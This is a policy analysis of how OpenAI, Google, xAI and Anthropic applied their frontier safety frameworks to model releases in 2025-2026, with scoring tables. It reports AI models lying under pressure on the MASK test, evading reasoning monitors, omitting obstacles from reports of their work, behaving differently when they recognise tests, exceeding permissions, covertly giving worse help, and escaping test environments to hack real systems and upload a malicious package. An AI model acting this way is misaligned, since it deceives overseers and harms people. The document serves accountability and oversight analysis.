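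The Midas Project said that the High rating alone should have triggered the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53 as well as its own policy. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed the model lacked this autonomy.

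The framework includes the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI can point out that, under the framework, staff must start by identifying how harm could plausibly happen in a particular deployment. If the harm requires autonomy, a model without autonomy may not need the safeguards.

But another table in the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a safeguards report, where its Safety Advisory Group could assess it, rather than using it to justify not writing one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's summary of the 2025 version, had concluded long before the dispute that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably"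 trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. So the Midas Project did not invent its interpretation to embarrass OpenAI, though the word "probably" suggests that the text wasn't perfectly clear.

The critics have the better reading, although OpenAI's is not absurd. Even on its own reading, OpenAI's position is weak, because it relied on proxies instead of a robust test for long-range autonomy, and some of the evidence suggested that the model had such autonomy. OpenAI itself wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking abilities because it couldn't rule them out, but it assumed that the model was safe on autonomy even though it couldn't firmly rule that out either.

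Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage. It found low rates of covert deception, so the immediate danger was probably small. But it also found that the model was much more capable of sabotage than earlier models, and warned that this may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these.

The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Changing the framework a month earlier would have taken very little effort and let people object while OpenAI could still act on their objections, whereas a note published with the model could only explain a decision OpenAI had already made.

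In August, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal hacking tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated a model Critical in cybersecurity for the first time. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI gave up much more by pausing than by anything it did in February, but the pause followed an incident, so the framework may not have been the only reason for it.

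### Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. It also sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.0 as the latest in February 2026. Gallagher quotes Google's commitment to run evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

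On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode that uses extra computing power on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of the update, since Deep Think should have done better than the ordinary model even before it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports results in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, but Google did not publish a new risk evaluation with the update.

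When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google DeepMind had published these in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The spokesperson later added that Google had run extra safety tests, which confirmed that the update was safe to launch. According to the blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its initial statement and took the position that the increase in capability did not trigger the framework's requirements.

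A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. Gallagher's inference, which is plausible but not certain, is that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model. That would mean customers had used an unannounced model for seven days. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so its first answer may have been loosely true.

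The evaluation found that the model had not reached any critical level. On a set of AI research tasks where human performance scores 1, it averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Its hacking abilities had also increased, but Deep Think mode did not add to them.

The wording Gallagher quotes supports the critics' view that an evaluation was due. Such a large jump on a major benchmark is hard to call immaterial, even if Deep Think's extra computing power accounts for some of it. According to Google's model card, the company also tests models at regular intervals and "when a significant capability jump is detected".

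Google's best defence is its "safety buffer". If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will stay below the corresponding critical level. But Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for hacking, so Google could not rely on the buffer for that risk.

When Google finished the evaluation matters more. If it finished before 12 February, it followed the main part of its rule and only published the results late. If it finished during the following week, a bad result would have come after people had started using the update. The card is dated only "February 2026", so outsiders can't tell which happened.

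### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had the most exact rule. In the risk management framework it published on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model's dishonesty rate be "less than 1 out of 2" on a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. For example, a model might correctly say that a drug failed its trial, then be told to act as the manufacturer's spokesperson and tell a reporter that the trial went well.

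This is a lenient limit, since a model can lie in 49 of 100 such situations and still pass. Within about a week, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, citing xAI's model card, puts the model's dishonesty rate at 71.9%.

AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, objected before The Midas Project did. Drew credits it with pointing out the violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

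xAI had put its justification in the model card. It wrote that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse, and that it was meant for programming. Because xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns".

The framework's text clearly supports the critics, because the limit has no exception for programming models. xAI could have cited a clause at the end of the framework, which allows that the expected benefits of a "type of release" may outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. But in the passages quoted from the card, xAI argued only that the risk was low. If the clause covered this release, it would cover almost any release, and the limit would restrict very little.

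xAI may still have been right that MASK is a poor test for a programming tool, which rarely has to speak to reporters. But xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a model that works with programs that let it edit files and run code. If such a model falsely reports that it has tested a change, an engineer could install broken software. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater for tools like this, not smaller. xAI could have dealt with the problem by writing a separate honesty test for programming models into the framework before it released one.

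Gallagher's other example is weaker. She writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but this seems to be a slip, because xAI's 50% limit applies to dishonesty. A model that was honest 49% of the time could be dishonest up to 51% of the time, which would exceed the limit. "Just below the threshold" makes sense only if 49% is the dishonesty rate. In that case xAI stayed within its limit by one percentage point, and Gallagher's objection is to the limit itself.

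Grok 4 Fast, which Gallagher doesn't mention, may be a better example. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, lists the model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI's framework doesn't specify which mode counts, so xAI could claim to have met the limit with a model that exceeds it in one mode.

In December 2025, xAI (2025) kept the limit in a new framework written to comply with SB 53. But in the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) gives no figure in the parts on loss of control and acceptable risk, and instead describes "a set of benchmarks" and an overall judgment based on all the evidence. xAI still reports MASK results, for instance in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), but readers no longer have a published limit to compare them with.

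### Exact rules are easier to break

xAI's breach was easy to detect because both the limit and the result were numbers. If the June 2026 wording had applied a year earlier, xAI could have released the same model with the same score, and nobody could have shown that it broke a rule.

Few rules in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed are as exact as the MASK limit. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could close much of the gap themselves.

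The disputes over OpenAI and Google illustrate the researchers' complaint about vague commitments. People who had read the same documents disagreed about what the rule required, and the company made the final decision because no outsider had the authority to do so.

A numerical limit can make a framework look better even if the company is about to exceed it. Outsiders may not notice how close the company is to the limit without independent audits, which the Future of Life Institute found missing from some frameworks.

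### What the law adds

xAI's framework was voluntary when the company released Grok Code Fast 1. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made following such a framework a legal duty and prohibited misleading statements about compliance. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice impose similar duties, though the code applies only to companies that sign it.

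These laws let companies decide most of the content, and some have written a separate document for the regulator in response. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

OpenAI has similarly designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary required by the EU code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its own, sometimes stricter, policy. The middle level for hacking in the *Frontier Governance Framework* closely resembles the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. But the table in the *Frontier Governance Framework* only describes each level and gives examples, without specifying the safeguards each level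 requires. If the February dispute happened again, OpenAI could argue that the disputed sentence was in a document the law doesn't cover.

These separate documents may have a more innocent explanation, because the laws use their own definitions and cover some risks that the older policies did not, such as harmful manipulation. xAI's June framework follows the structure of the EU code, so the MASK limit may have disappeared because someone reorganised the document. But lawyers also have a reason to remove a figure that could later be used to prove a violation.

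Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball defends the lighter approach because he thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. She agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details, but objects to leaving those details to the companies. She suggests copying financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

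No penalty for any of these releases appears to be public, and California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for OpenAI, which Gallagher says was valued at $730 billion. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit might worry the company more.

The European Commission may act sooner, though over different conduct. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

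Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired before anyone has decided what they should check. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

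Auditors could settle some factual questions, such as whether Google finished its evaluation before 12 February. They would be less useful where the rule is weak. An auditor checking xAI's original policy could have reported that 71.9% is more than 50%, but under the June 2026 version the auditor would have to decide whether xAI's overall judgment was reasonable. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

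### Scoring the three releases

The scores for xAI apply to Grok Code Fast 1, since Grok 4.1 Thinking appears to have met the limit.

| Marker | GPT-5.3-Codex | Updated Deep Think | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the decision | Partly present: OpenAI rated the model before selling it, but was already using it internally. | Cannot be told: Google says it tested before launch, but gives no dates. | Present: the model card published the score and defended the release. |
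| 2. Named choice | Present: the rating determined the safeguards for this model. | Partly present: the published evaluation is for Gemini 3.1 Pro. | Present: the limit was a condition of deployment. |
| 3. Written response | Partly present: OpenAI narrowed one requirement on launch day. | Partly present: the framework sets levels, but Google decided that the update did not trigger it. | Partly present: a vague clause lets benefits outweigh a bad score. |
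| 4. Bad result possible | Present: OpenAI gave a High rating without proof of danger. | Partly present: an earlier model had reached an alert threshold. | Present: the model failed the test. |
| 5. Answer from someone with power | Partly present: the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards, but the card does not record leadership's reasons. | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
| 6. Owner, money and date | Partly present: staff spent months on misuse safeguards, but the misalignment work has no public deadline. | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
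| 7. Outside checks | Partly present: outsiders tested the model, but could not rule on the disputed wording. | Partly present: outsiders saw results a week after launch. | Partly present: watchdogs could compare the score with the limit, but had no power to act. |

Only OpenAI's assessment clearly changed a release, by leading the company to add the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI could add these and still launch the model. The safeguards OpenAI left out would have applied to its own staff's daily work and might have slowed them down.

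xAI's case is awkward for the markers. The company tested the right model, had a numerical limit and got a clear failure, yet released the model anyway. Silicon Valley Bank's managers also failed their own tests and carried on. In both cases the test worked, but nobody with the power to insist on a response did so in time.

The outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November could judge whether a planned launch meets the framework as written, which might settle disputes over wording before the release. Their opinion would be most useful if OpenAI had to publish it before the launch, even when the company disagreed.

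## System cards and the release decisions they record

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although its policy would have allowed the company to sell it. This is the opposite of the GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 cases.

### What Anthropic found

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. So before most staff could use it, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February.

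Testing then revealed a large jump in hacking ability. Without human help, the model could find "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that used them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the card, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

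Outsiders can check these findings more easily than most results in a system card, and much more easily than a claim that a model gives little help with biological weapons. OpenBSD's developers could see the flaw and had fixed it by the time of the announcement. For many flaws that still needed fixing, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets others confirm later that the company had the details in April.

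Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and its competitor Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The terms limited their use to cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use so they could start repairing their software before attackers had similar models.

### A decision outside the policy

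A footnote in the card states that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic assessed the model under the policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

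So Anthropic restricted the model based on a separate judgment about what its tests had found, not because of the policy. This is probably the clearest case of an AI company's tests changing who could use a model, and not just which filters the company added. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't selling generally.

The evidence is still weaker than in Citigroup's case, because Citigroup had filed its dividend plan before the Fed rejected it, whereas Anthropic had not publicly promised a general release in April. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to restrict access. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost partners $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $125 per million output tokens. A model at that price is presumably expensive to run, so Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to offer it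 widely. A reputation for building something too dangerous to sell may also be good publicity. But a company that was only short of computing power could have limited each customer's use without restricting customers to security work.

The drawback of deciding this way is that nobody could have accused Anthropic of breaking a rule if it had released the model. Its account of the decision doesn't specify a test score that would trigger a restriction or identify who decided. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model affects the company's Risk Report, which is a separate question from whether to release the model.

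Anthropic also used its judgment where the policy did have a threshold. A model crosses the threshold for new kinds of weapons if it can "significantly help" capable teams make them. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already do this because they make people more productive in general. It applied the threshold as intended, which requires help more like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording.

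OpenAI had made a similar argument about GPT-5.3-Codex two months earlier. Anthropic's argument is more convincing, since a threshold that nearly every useful model crosses wouldn't help anyone decide anything. But both companies discovered that their rules were badly worded while they were assessing a model they wanted to use.

### When the card appears

Anthropic published the card on 7 April, six weeks after its staff started using the model and several weeks after many of the partners did. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that this was too late, because the policy calls for a public discussion of risks when Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model.

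Whether the post is right depends partly on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as releasing it. The card is inconsistent about this. It applies the policy's rule for released models to Mythos Preview, but a footnote two pages later says the model "has not been released".

The delay matters because a model can damage its developer's systems or be stolen while only staff are using it. Anthropic writes that it found some problems in its safety processes only after it had used the model internally. Late in testing, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. Outsiders learned of this in April, too late to object before internal use began in February.

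In 2025, companies had sometimes published cards even later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks afterwards. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. But in July, OpenAI published the card for ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, on launch day. It rated the product High in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. As with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, the precaution led to more safeguards, and the launch went ahead.

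### From a few dozen organisations to everyone

In April, Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to all its users. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less capable model.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had looser safeguards and access to it stayed restricted. If someone asks Fable 5 for risky help with hacking or biology, it either refuses or passes the request to a less capable model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

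This is roughly what Anthropic had said it would do. But the April announcement set no standard for how well the safeguards had to work, so it is hard to tell whether they had become good enough or Anthropic had become less willing to wait.

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, reports that Anthropic suspended access to both versions three days after launch because of a US export-control directive. Access to Fable 5 had apparently returned by 24 July, when Anthropic described it as its most capable model for general use. The directive cut off every customer's access to a model, which none of Anthropic's own thresholds had done.

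In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals. By 9 November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone could use Fable, and organisations doing security or biomedical work could apply for Mythos. The price had fallen to less than a third of Mythos Preview's. Anthropic had moved from restricting the whole model to restricting particular uses of it.

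OpenAI has a written threshold for hacking and reached a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical. It planned to give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and to include more defenders later. Without those abilities, the model went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and was due to reach ordinary subscribers within days.

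Both companies restricted much the same abilities, although only one had a rule. This suggests that the rule mattered less than how dangerous each company thought its model was. But the two decisions may not have been independent, because OpenAI could learn from what Anthropic had done five months earlier.

### The newest cards

Anthropic and OpenAI released their latest models eight days apart in November 2026, so their assessments are fairly easy to compare. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is from February, before Gemini 4, and is too old for a fair comparison.

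| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 November | 17 November |
| Dates of tests | Not established | An outside biology test ran from 26 October to 13 November |
| Version tested | One underlying model with two sets of safeguards | One underlying model with several sets of safeguards, including launch candidates |
| Biology | Threshold for new kinds of weapons not crossed | High |
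| Hacking | No threshold in the policy | Critical |
| AI research | Threshold not crossed | High |
| Who decides | The Responsible Scaling Officer judges the risk under the policy | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Changed because of a test | Not established | Refusals of some dangerous requests |

The best evidence that a test changed one of these models comes from an outside evaluator. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone get around DNA screening, the checks that companies run before they make DNA to order. The model can refuse to help, and separate filters can block the exchange.

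With the filters turned off, the first version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI about this on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied a new version, which refused every request, and launched the model on 17 November. Given these dates, the test very likely led to the fix.

The full safeguards would have protected ordinary customers anyway, because every version that had them refused all the requests. But filters can fail, or be missing as they were for Anthropic's contractors, and in those cases a model that refuses by itself would still give some protection.

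OpenAI's own tests also led to changes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company adjusted what both GPT-6.2 models would refuse after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. Other bad results did not stop the release. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Mowshowitz doesn't think OpenAI has a plan to fix the monitoring problem. Companies can retrain a model in a week or so to refuse certain requests, but nobody yet knows how to keep its reasoning easy to monitor.

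The biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 had no obvious pass mark. Anthropic had teams use the model on difficult scientific projects, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold for new kinds of weapons, but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. If Anthropic had set that number beforehand, readers could tell how close the model came.

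He disagrees with Anthropic about automated research, citing METR's estimate of the company's speed-up. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first model it had released with that rating. The two companies' ratings are compatible because High is the lower of OpenAI's two levels, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the earlier rate.

### Models that notice the test

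A safety test is less informative if the model knows it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how the Mythos 5.2 system card deals with this. Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits. In 43% of them, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

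cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the situations that it believes are real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of the tests, an audit will find misbehaviour in only 2.3% of cases, a little over half the true rate.

The error could also go the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave more recklessly. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026.

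### Decisions that followed incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One of the models, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 before releasing it in June.

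The incidents changed Anthropic's assessment. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Fable 5, the general version of the same model, as very low. On 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessment to low, citing the incidents and the August Risk Report. The 5.2 card also has a section on whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public software repositories, which looks like a response to what Mythos 5 had done.

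Hacking incidents appear to explain the August Risk Report's higher rating for misalignment, while its rating for biological risk rose because contractors had used models without filters. Both increases followed problems in practice, and neither came from a model reaching a capability threshold. But the report's discussion of automated research still depended on the written threshold, so it would be an exaggeration to say that hacking incidents shaped the report more than any written threshold did.

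Anthropic released Fable 5.1 together with the system card that announced the higher rating, so the rating caused no delay that outsiders can see. It could still influence later decisions, for example by making it easier for safety staff to ask for better monitoring.

OpenAI also changed its testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on that incident, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of attempts. If a model passes 100 out of 100 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. A company may also fix the particular behaviour that embarrassed it and miss a similar one.

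Public anger changed one safeguard faster than any of these incidents did. When Fable 5 launched, it deliberately gave users worse help with building advanced AI, without telling them. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Dean Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the safeguard so that the model tells users when it refuses or passes on a request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 notes, in a changelog entry from two days after the launch, that an earlier version described the original safeguard. Publishing that description may have helped critics object, but only after the release.

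### Scoring the cards

The scores below are for the two releases in which a test most clearly changed something.

| Marker | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the decision | Partly present: the tests came before the April decision, but staff had used the model for six weeks. | Partly present: SecureBio reported a fault 18 days before launch, but OpenAI was also using the model internally. |
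| 2. Named choice | Present: Anthropic was deciding who should have this model. | Present: the tests and ratings concerned this model's safeguards. |
| 3. Written response | Absent: the policy has no threshold for hacking. | Partly present: High and Critical ratings require safeguards, but OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient. |
| 4. Bad result possible | Present: the findings kept the model from general release. | Present: OpenAI gave a new High rating, and SecureBio found a fault. |
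| 5. Answer from someone with power | Cannot be told: Anthropic's account of the decision doesn't identify who made it. | Partly present: leadership makes the final decision, but most of the deliberation is private. |
| 6. Owner, money and date | Partly present: partners received free use to find and fix flaws, but the safeguards for a general release had no deadline. | Partly present: OpenAI fixed the refusals before launch, but Mowshowitz saw no plan for the monitoring problem. |
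| 7. Outside checks | Partly present: software developers could confirm the flaws, but had no say in the decision. | Partly present: SecureBio published its own findings, 15 days after launch. |

Mythos Preview has the worst possible score on the third marker, yet a test changed its release more than any other. Anthropic was willing to act without a rule in April, when it could give the model to a few dozen partners and expected to sell a safer version later. A written threshold would matter more if the company got a similar result just before a launch that was very hard to postpone.
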